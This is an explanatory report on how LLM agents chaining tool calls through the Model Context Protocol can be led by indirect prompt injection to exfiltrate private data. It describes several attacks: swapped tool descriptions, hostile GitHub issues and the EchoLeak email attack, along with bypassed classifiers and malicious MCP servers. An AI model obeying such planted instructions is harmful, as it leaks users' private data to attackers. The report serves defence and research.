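# Securing tool-use protocols for LLM agents: filtering chained tool outputs and constraining outbound data

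## How agents chain tool calls and how data can leak

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that search the web, read a file, query a database or send a message. Agents often chain these actions, so that the output of one tool shapes the next request. Chaining makes agents useful for work with many steps, but it also lets a stranger's text enter through one tool and influence what the agent does with another. If the agent also has access to private data, the stranger may be able to make it send that data to someone not entitled to it, which security engineers call exfiltration. Most published defences work on either the text that comes in or the data that goes out.

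### The agent loop

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. If it is a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a message to the user, and a single turn can include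 hundreds of calls.

The model only produces requests in text, and the surrounding program either carries out or refuses each one. This matters for security because ordinary code can check a request before the program acts on it.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one query, including both input and output. The program keeps the task's history in that window, including earlier tool calls and their outputs. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic notes that the transformer, the architecture behind LLMs, lets every token attend to every other token in the context. A sentence from a web page retrieved in the second tool call can therefore still affect the arguments of the fortieth call.

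Conventional software usually receives different kinds of input through separate channels. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues observe that an agent puts everything into a single context memory with only textual separators between the parts. They class the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, and tool outputs as untrusted because the agent does not fully control the environment that produces them. Reference databases and training data fall somewhere between.

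### The Model Context Protocol

Before late 2024, connecting a model to a new data source generally meant writing a custom connector. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications discover and call tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* names David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers as its creators. In MCP, the host is the AI application that the user works with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, on the user's machine or over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). The US National Security Agency's security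 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls MCP the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services.

Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. That separation applies to the connections but not to the model's context. According to the protocol's documentation, the host merges the tools of all connected servers into one registry and returns each result to the model as part of the conversation. The model can therefore move data between servers by copying one server's output into a call to another, and only the host can prevent this. The protocol leaves most such enforcement to the host's developers.

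### A running example

An office assistant might have one tool that fetches public web pages, one that opens files in the user's private folder, and one that sends messages. The user could ask the assistant to look up a supplier's current prices on the supplier's website, compare them with the prices in a confidential contract, and message the result to a colleague.

| Step | Tool call | What crosses a trust boundary |
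|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the supplier's web page | Outside text enters the context |
| 2 | Open the contract | Private data enters the context |
| 3 | Send a message | Data can leave |

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between components that should not trust each other without checks. After step 2, the context contains both a stranger's text and the contract, and the model uses both to choose the recipient and write the message. Normally, the colleague receives a price comparison. But if the page contains hostile instructions and the model follows them, it could send the contract terms to someone else. The attacker would not need a password or a bug in any of the tools, because each tool would be working as its developer intended.

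Swapping steps 1 and 2 would not help much, since the contract would still be in the context when the page arrived. The order in the table is a little worse, because text from the page can also influence which file the assistant opens.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the general name for such attacks. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, coined the term in 2022. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that it refers to mixing trusted and untrusted content in the same context, although many people now use it for any trick that gets a chatbot to produce something embarrassing.

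In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read later, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The supplier's web page in the example is a case of the indirect form. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They argued that when a model processes text retrieved from outside, this is comparable to running a stranger's code. Researchers have since moved toward studying the indirect form. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 20 deal with it and 17 with the direct form.

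Model providers already label each piece of text, including web pages, with a role such as system, user or tool, and train models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels determine how a model internally represents the source of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained small classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Since only the label varied, the classifiers could learn nothing else. They then applied the classifiers to a harmless conversation about gardening. With correct labels, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's text. The labels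 made almost no difference because the model was judging the source of the text by how it sounded.

Ye and colleagues found that the same measure predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Their attack tests covered OpenAI models of the GPT-5 generation, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Their explanation of why defences disappoint will probably stay relevant for longer. They argue that current models resist injections mainly when the wording resembles attacks from their training, so new wording may get through. A model that resisted because it perceived the text as tool output would do so whatever the wording.

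OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. For example, a request on a supplier's page for visitors to confirm their contract details may contain no suspicious string for a filter to find.

### Why the SQL remedy does not transfer

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old and now has a reliable remedy. Applications use SQL to query databases. If an application pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, a visitor can type SQL code and the database will run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the SQL code in advance and leaves a placeholder for the input. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance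 on software security, gives the example of an account lookup by customer name. If someone enters code in the name field, the database only searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. A database engine can handle code and values separately, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. An LLM has no such separation because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark certain passages as data, or scan for known attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. Two weeks later, OpenAI took much the same position about its own browser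 agent, writing that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

This argument is based on how the models work. If it is right, better training could lower the failure rate, though how far is unclear, but could not guarantee that a model never fails. The difference between a low failure rate and none matters because an attacker can usually try again. Willison makes this point about commercial products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which is a failing grade in web security.

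David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a term from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler held authority from both its own licence and the user's request, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output using a capability supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file could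 not supply one for it.

The office assistant is in a similar position. It opens the contract and sends messages with the user's authority, but some of the text that shapes those actions comes from someone with no authority. A programmer could separate the two sources for the compiler, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can do this reliably inside the model. The resulting advice is to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, put deterministic controls around the model (checks in ordinary code, which give the same answer whatever the model produces), and reconsider using an LLM where the remaining risk is intolerable.

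David C also endorses a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is appealingly simple, but in the running example it would stop the assistant from doing what the user asked. After reading the supplier's page, the assistant would have only the supplier's rights, so it could not open the contract. Wang and colleagues found a related difficulty when they tested eight defences on tasks where the agent must use what it reads to decide what to do next. No defence was trustworthy, useful and fast at once, and some appeared secure on older tests largely because they suppressed the outside text.

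### The lethal trifecta and the two places to act

Willison's "lethal trifecta" judges an agent's risk by three capabilities alone: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data. The office assistant has all three, one per step. Removing any one would prevent the leak, because the attacker needs the web page to give the model instructions, the contract as something to steal, and at least one outbound channel to send it out. The test covers only theft. An agent that cannot send anything out could still follow an attacker's instructions to delete a file or give its user a false answer.

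A single tool can have more than one of the three capabilities in the table. An email tool has the whole trifecta, since it can read strangers' messages, access private ones and send new ones. The page fetcher can also leak data, because fetching a page means sending a request to somebody's server, and Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can carry data out with it. Data could therefore still leave through step 1 if the messaging tool were removed from the example. MCP makes this risk worse because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and a user can assemble the trifecta from servers that are each harmless alone.

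Access to private data is often the reason for having the assistant, so defenders concentrate on the other two capabilities. They can inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, which NSA guidance recommends even for tools an organisation has already vetted. In the example, this check falls between steps 1 and 2. Defenders can also restrict where data may go. The same guidance recommends a filtering proxy, which passes only approved outbound connections, or data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outbound data and blocks what matches protected material. This check belongs at step 3, and also at step 1 because the page request is outbound too.

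The incoming check is harder because it must recognise hostile meaning in an unlimited variety of wordings. An outgoing check can compare a destination with a list, and the result is the same even if the model is confused. This seems to match practice, since Willison says vendors usually responded to researchers' reports of leaks in commercial products by closing the route out. But an outgoing check protects only the routes it covers. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies to its own command-line tool but not to tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A list of approved destinations also doesn't determine whether a recipient should see a particular document. The colleague in the example can properly receive a price comparison, but perhaps not the full contract.

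## What the Model Context Protocol requires and what it leaves open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets few binding rules for the host, the AI application that connects to tool servers. Yet in the office assistant example, only the host handles both the supplier's web page and the confidential contract. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP blog lists no newer one.

### From tool listing to result

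A host asks each server for a list of its tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification, each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. Schemas use JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. An entry can also include an output schema and annotations, the server's own statements about how the tool behaves.

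To use a tool, the client (the host's connection to that server) sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. In the specification's example, the tool is `get_weather` and the only argument is the location, New York. The server replies with a few lines of text giving the temperature and conditions.

| Message | Field | Why it matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | `description` | The server's author writes it and the model reads it |
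| Listing | `inputSchema` | It limits what a call can contain |
| Listing | `outputSchema` | It lets the client check the form of a result |
| Listing | `annotations` | They can influence whether the host asks for approval |
| Call | `arguments` | They carry data out of the host |
| Result | `content` | It brings text, images or audio into the model's context |
| Result | `structuredContent` | It holds data that the client can check against the output schema |
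| Result | `isError` | It marks a failure, whose text usually goes to the model too |

The last row is easy to overlook. The specification recommends passing a failed tool's error text to the model so it can correct its arguments and try again. A filter that examined only successful results would miss that text. A result can also contain links for the client to fetch, which leads to further requests. Or it can contain a request for more information from the user, which the client collects and sends back when it repeats the call.

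Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that hosts tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. According to the NSA, attackers have used name collisions to get their own code loaded in place of a legitimate tool.

### Binding rules for servers, advice for clients

The specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that a developer can set aside for good reason. Servers must validate all tool inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, validate results before passing them to the model, set timeouts and log tool use for audit. A human should always be able to refuse a call.

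Showing tool inputs to the user is optional under the Model Context Protocol, even though it is the measure aimed most directly at leaks. The stated reason for it is to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

This division of duties is awkward because a hostile server can ignore the rules. An honest server, such as the one that fetches the supplier's page, must sanitise its output, but the list of duties doesn't define sanitising, and the server has no way to determine which sentences the host's model will treat as instructions. The host is better placed to check the output, but it can comply without validating anything or showing the user anything.

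The NSA quotes a statement in the protocol's documentation that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." This is true of servers' duties too, yet the specification makes those mandatory. A stronger reason for leniency toward hosts is that they differ. A chat application can show a dialog before each call, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls in one turn would become unusable if it did so.

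### What an output schema can check

The specification illustrates output schemas with a second weather tool. Its schema requires a numeric temperature, a numeric humidity and a string describing the conditions. A valid result might contain 22.5, 65 and "Partly cloudy".

The temperature field can't carry an instruction because it must be a number. If the server returns a sentence there, the check fails and the client can discard the result. The conditions field accepts any text, however, so a paragraph of hostile instructions would pass the check and reach the model.

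A developer can narrow the gap by allowing only a fixed list of values, such as "clear", "cloudy" and "rain". In the running example, a dedicated price tool could return a product code from a known list, a number and a currency. The supplier could still quote a false price, but could not use those fields to tell the assistant to send the contract somewhere. However, the tool could no longer pass on delivery terms or anything else the supplier puts in prose. Free text needs the filtering methods covered in a later section.

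Output schemas are optional. If a tool has one, the server must conform to it, but checking is recommended rather than required for the client. For compatibility with older clients, a tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as plain text. A hostile server could make the two copies differ, so if a client validated the structured copy and gave the model the text copy, the validation would not cover what the model read.

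According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July revision lets schemas use any keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12 and lets structured content be any JSON value. Developers can therefore write more exact schemas, but a schema that accepts any string is still valid.

### Tool annotations

Annotations describe how risky a tool is to call. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside entities. If a tool has no annotations, a client should assume that it can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside entities.

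Clients must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise a server could label a file-deleting tool as read-only, and a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run it. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Model Context Protocol project, 2026), a post by the maintainers, recounts the debate over this rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

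The maintainers see several uses for hints. A host can ask for confirmation before a destructive call and skip it for a read-only tool from a trusted server. A company that runs its own servers can feed the hints into a policy engine, a program that applies rules to each call. One of the post's example rules blocks tools that reach external systems once a session has accessed private data. For the office assistant, that rule would block the message after step 2. A softer version would send the message to the user for approval.

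The maintainers also acknowledge in the post that annotations do not make a model resist injected instructions, and that a dishonest server can lie in them. Annotations "aren't enforcement", they write, and they recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration. They add that a label on one tool cannot show how risky the tool is in combination with others, which is the concern behind Willison's lethal trifecta.

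In March 2026, when the post appeared, many servers shipped without annotations, and clients varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults. Most clients trusted every server the user had installed, so the one binding rule, which concerns untrusted servers, had little effect in them.

The existing hints also don't indicate whether a tool reads private data, which is the information the example policy needs most. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March, including one on trust and sensitivity written by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI. The Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations lists as an open question whether tool responses should have annotations too. Annotating responses could matter more than adding further labels to tools, because the same page fetcher can return a company's internal handbook or a stranger's website, and a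 fixed label on the fetcher can't distinguish between them.

### Copying parameters into headers

A company may want a check that does not depend on the host or on a server's description of itself. It can run this check in a network proxy between the host and the server. Remote MCP servers receive calls as HTTP requests, and the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specification now requires clients to copy the request type and tool name into the headers, so that a proxy can identify the tool an agent is calling without parsing the body.

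Servers can also mark individual parameters that clients must copy into headers. In the specification's example of a database tool, the client sends the region in both a header and the body, but the query only in the body. If the assistant's messaging tool marked its recipient parameter, a company proxy could check each recipient against a staff list and block messages to anyone not on it, without reading the messages.

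If the header and body of a call disagree, a proxy that checks only the header could approve a message to a colleague while the server sends it to a stranger named in the body. The protocol therefore requires servers that process the body to compare the two and reject any mismatch. Older versions of the protocol don't have this rule, so a proxy that enforces policy should reject calls that use them.

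Copying parameter values into headers also exposes them to every intermediary that handles the request. The specification advises developers not to mark passwords, keys, access tokens or personal data for copying. An email address is personal data, so developers should normally leave it unmarked, even though it is the most useful parameter for preventing leaks. An internal staff number might work instead.

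The mechanism has other gaps. It covers only single numbers, true-or-false values and pieces of text, so a tool that accepts a list of recipients cannot copy that list into a header. Local servers that communicate with the host outside HTTP don't use headers. The proxy can inspect only the call to the server, so a hostile server could forward the message anywhere after receiving it.

### What changed in July 2026

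The largest change was the removal of sessions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier for the client to repeat in later requests. Now each request is independent and carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. Akamai, a security company, says this eliminates risks such as protocol session hijacking, but warns that developers must now protect any state their applications keep.

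A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. The specification's guidance describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", meaning that knowing it should not by itself grant access. The server should therefore check the caller's permission each time. A server without authentication cannot check who is calling, and anyone with the handle can use it, so the guidance recommends a long random value with a limited lifetime. The handle still sits in the model's context beside text from strangers, and an injection could leak it like any other private data.

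The revision also restricts requests that servers initiate. Earlier versions let a server use an open connection to ask the user a question or to have the host's model generate text, which is called sampling. A server can now make these requests only in its reply to a call. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate, earlier versions only recommended tying server requests to a client request, but every prompt will now trace back to something the user or agent started. Sampling is being phased out, though it will keep working for at least twelve months.

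The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification still makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over HTTP should use OAuth, a standard that lets an application access an account with a limited token instead of the user's password. The July revision tightened the login process. When a login response identifies the authorization server that issued it, the client must check that this is the server it expected before using the response. Clients also must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. These rules prevent a hostile authorization server from obtaining a login code that an honest one issued.

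By June 2025, the Model Context Protocol already required clients to name the server for which they wanted a token. The protocol's current *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens issued for anyone else and forbids them from passing a client's token on to another service. These rules limit the damage from stolen or misdirected tokens, but they do not help when the assistant itself follows instructions on a hostile page, because the resulting call carries a valid token.

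The revision deprecates the feature that let servers send log messages to clients. The recommended replacements are the local error stream and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The specification now documents how to attach trace identifiers to requests, which can help investigators link the calls in a chain that crosses several servers. It still recommends keeping an audit log but does not require one.

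These changes protect a connection only when the software at both ends supports them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that support was still rolling out across the company's products on release day. Clients may also fall back to older protocol versions when a server requires it.

### The NSA's criticisms after the revision

The NSA (2026) released its guidance on 20 May 2026, ten weeks before the revision. The guidance cites the November 2025 specification, and some of its criticisms of the protocol are now out of date.

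| Criticism | Position since July 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Servers can query clients and sometimes act through them | Servers can make requests only in reply to a call | Largely answered |
| The protocol does not tie a session to an identity | Sessions are gone, but authorization is optional | Partly answered |
| Clients and servers cannot exchange role-based permissions | Servers may list only the tools a token permits, without a common scheme of roles | Stands |
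| A trusted server can change without new approval | Servers should notify clients that subscribe to changes | Stands |
| The protocol sets no rules for the life of a token | Short lifetimes are advice, and one renewal rule is binding | Partly answered |
| Messages have no signatures or replay protection | The list of changes includes neither | Stands |
| Developers decide what to log | Clients should log tool use | Stands |

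Authorization was optional in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification that the NSA cites, and it remains optional in the revision, so the underlying cause of the identity problem is not fixed. A client should now identify itself in each request, but without authorization that identity is unverified.

The NSA's claim in May that the core Model Context Protocol specification mandated nothing about token lifecycles was probably too strong even then. The current specification requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens, which clients use to obtain new access tokens, when they are issued to clients that cannot keep a secret. The changelog does not list this rule as new.

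The specification allows a server's list of tools to change and does not require the host to ask the user for approval again. This gap is more serious for chained calls. A user might approve a harmless weather tool, and its server could later offer access to files or give the model a different description to read. A host can close the gap by storing a fingerprint of each approved tool definition and asking the user again when the definition changes.

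The revision may have slightly worsened the problem of repeated actions. The NSA objected that the protocol does not ensure that running an operation twice has the same effect as running it once. Clients can no longer resume a broken response and must send the call again as a new request. If the connection fails after the server has sent the assistant's message, the colleague could receive it twice. A payment tool could likewise pay twice, and the protocol's only warning about such repeats is an annotation.

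### Does MCP make attacks easier?

The NSA's sheet cites an experiment that tried to measure how much risk the protocol itself adds. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected tools from existing security tests to agents both through MCP servers and through direct function calls, keeping the tools, attacks, prompting strategy and network delay the same. Across 847 attack scenarios, the overall attack success rate was 52.8% with MCP and 26.4% without it.

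The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the MCP total includes attacks through sampling, which succeeded 67.2% of the time and have no equivalent in the direct set-up. In the three categories that allow a comparison, the gap ranged from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The experiment also used models from 2024 and examined the December 2024 specification, so it cannot show how current models behave under the July 2026 rules. It is also hard to see why the same hostile text in a tool output would succeed more often against the same model just because it arrived through MCP. An unnoticed difference in how the two set-ups presented results to the model could be responsible.

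The gap was widest for attacks that spread from one server to another. A likely cause is that MCP lets the host mix every server's output in one context. Maloyan and Namiot also measured how restricting that mixing affects attack success and task completion. With no restriction, these attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. Blocking all flow between servers cut attack success to 8.7%, but task completion fell to 61.8%. Asking the user to approve each flow resulted in 31.7% attack success and 87.4% task completion, assuming users read the requests carefully. If the office assistant's three tools came from separate servers, a complete block would prevent it from finishing its task, because the message to the colleague has to combine what the other two tools return.

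## Documented leaks through connected tools

In spring 2025, researchers used working products to show that text arriving through a connected tool can make an agent leak private data. The best-documented real attacks since then have mostly relied on hostile software or stolen credentials instead.

### WhatsApp, April 2025

On 7 April 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, which demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to two MCP servers. One was a trustworthy server that let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a harmless trivia tool. After the user approved that tool, the server replaced its description with hostile instructions about sending WhatsApp messages.

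The agent never had to call the trivia tool. The tool's new description entered the model's context, and that was enough to change how the model used WhatsApp. In a test with the code editor Cursor, the agent sent the user's chat history to a phone number the researchers had chosen. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the leak because the agent sent the message from the user's own WhatsApp account.

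The trust boundary failed between one server's description and the model's use of another server. The host required approval once, but not again when the description changed. Cursor displayed a dialog for the user to confirm the outgoing message, but it identified the recipient only by number and did not show the whole text.

Two days later Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no hostile server, only a WhatsApp message sent to the user. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this version harder to carry out and suggested that models may give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions. This explanation would fit how providers train models to rank sources, but one experiment is weak evidence for it.

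Invariant Labs reported no fix for either version. *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a separate flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server, which accepted local requests without authentication and could expose files. Version 0.2.1 of the server fixed the flaw. Authentication would not have stopped the 2025 demonstrations, since the agent already had permission to use the account.

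### GitHub, May 2025

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a demonstration that needed only one server, GitHub's own. The researchers connected it to Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus. The test account had a public repository and several private ones.

Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing hostile instructions. The test user then asked the agent to look through the open issues. The agent read the hostile one, opened the private repositories and published some of their contents in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and the user's plan to move abroad.

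The GitHub MCP attack leaked data from private repositories to a public one. The server works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so the agent could read the private repositories and write to the public one. The NSA describes this as a case of excessive permissions that let "malicious or compromised tools" move data. That description is misleading because the demonstration involved no such tool, and vetting the server would not have prevented the leak.

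Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have refused. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching.

According to Invariant Labs, GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing its server. Invariant recommended continuous monitoring and a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also block any task that spans two repositories. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a narrower measure, which scans tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. It might catch a leaked access token, but it would probably miss a salary, which doesn't look like a credential.

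The same weakness turned up in automated build systems, which may run with nobody watching. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a December 2025 disclosure by the security company Aikido Security. Aikido researcher Rein Daelman filed an issue on the repository for Google's Gemini CLI coding agent, and the agent handling the issue leaked the repository's access keys. Google patched the flaw within four days.

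### Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that retrieves relevant emails and work documents and adds them to the model's context. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published the finding as EchoLeak on 11 June. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

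The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to take any particular action. Once Copilot had retrieved the email, anything in the context could leak. Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions and a filter to remove suspicious links, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the attack got past both. Willison (2025) had seen the same basic pattern in a dozen earlier products, where private data leaked through a link.

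EchoLeak was also a researchers' demonstration. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed user data. Microsoft runs the whole product, so it was able to deliver the fix without customers having to do anything. No single company has that control when a user combines one company's host with servers from several others.

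### Servers built to steal

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, publishes an MCP server. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security found a fake version on npm, a public library of software packages. The attacker had copied Postmark's code, published it under the same name and added a function that sent the attacker a copy of every email, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*.

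The copied emails included password-reset links, invoices and customer data. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports 1,643 downloads. Koi Security estimated that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, which must be a rough estimate, since a download does not show that anyone used the package. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi Security made contact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* points out that this did not remove the versions already on users' machines, which kept copying emails.

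Similar attacks followed in 2026. In February, criminals got a doctored copy of a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, into a legitimate MCP registry. They had spent three months building fake developer accounts to make the copy look credible. It stole browser passwords and session tokens, according to UpGuard.

In November the security company Apiiro reported fake servers on GitHub that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. They installed password-stealing software and a program that tampered with the clipboard to divert cryptocurrency. The attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 since February, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The malware ran as soon as the agent started the server, before any tool call, so requiring approval for every call would not have stopped it from running.

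### Stolen credentials and saved histories in 2026

Mittwald, a German web host, offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. An attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token shows that someone has already logged in, so anyone who steals one does not need the password. According to the company's incident report, which David (2026) summarises in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, the attacker compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald suspects that the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the timing of log entries. David recommends narrowing the tokens' scope, logging their use and reviewing the server before launch, as a security engineer would for any online service.

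Attackers who breached the company behind Cursor obtained an access key from Fireworks AI, which Cursor used to train and run models. The key opened a store of old saved histories from Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025, some of which still contained credentials. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the attackers reportedly used those credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems. They also used a stolen marketplace credential to distribute two malicious versions of the Claude Code extension to as many as 5,000 users.

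Cursor says that fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed. The case still shows a risk in the usual advice to log everything an agent does. A password in a tool output may stay in the log for a year after the task ends, and anyone with access to the log can use it.

The largest loss was at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, although AI's role in it is hard to judge. Attackers compromised an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October 2026 they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they began a theft that totaled $6.3 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes no prompt injection. If the attackers just used the tool with the engineer's permissions, filtering its outputs would have made no difference. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake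 job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

### Permitted steps, harmful combination

In the WhatsApp, GitHub and Copilot demonstrations, the agent leaked data using only steps it had permission to take. Each demonstration had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

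| Demonstration | Source of hostile text | Private data within reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, two servers | A changed tool description | Chat history | A WhatsApp message |
| WhatsApp, one server | An incoming message | Contacts | A WhatsApp message |
| GitHub | A public issue | Private repositories | A public pull request |
| Copilot | An email | Emails and work documents | A link |

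Only the leak in the first row involved two servers. Blocking all flows between servers, the strictest setting that Maloyan and Namiot tested, would not have stopped the other three, because in each the hostile text and the private data reached the model through the same server or product. A useful boundary has to separate data by who wrote it and who may read it, even within one tool.

This also explains why the WhatsApp and GitHub cases had no obvious fix. A software flaw normally has an owner who can repair it, but in the GitHub case each step worked correctly and the mistake was in the sequence. GitHub's server returned an issue, then returned private files to their owner's agent, then published a pull request. The problem can spread further when one agent's output becomes another agent's input, which the NSA describes as a systemic risk in chained MCP processes.

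The real attacks fit this pattern less well. The fake Postmark server misused a legitimate permission, since any email tool has to handle the emails it sends, but its code was malicious and a review could have exposed it. Mittwald's server had an ordinary flaw.

Criminals may be interested in prompt injection but find malware easier and more reliable for now. Malware is also easier for investigators to find because it leaves files on a disk, whereas an injected agent leaves a record of normal tool calls made from the user's own account. A victim might never learn that the user did not ask for those calls.

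### How common are servers and injection attempts?

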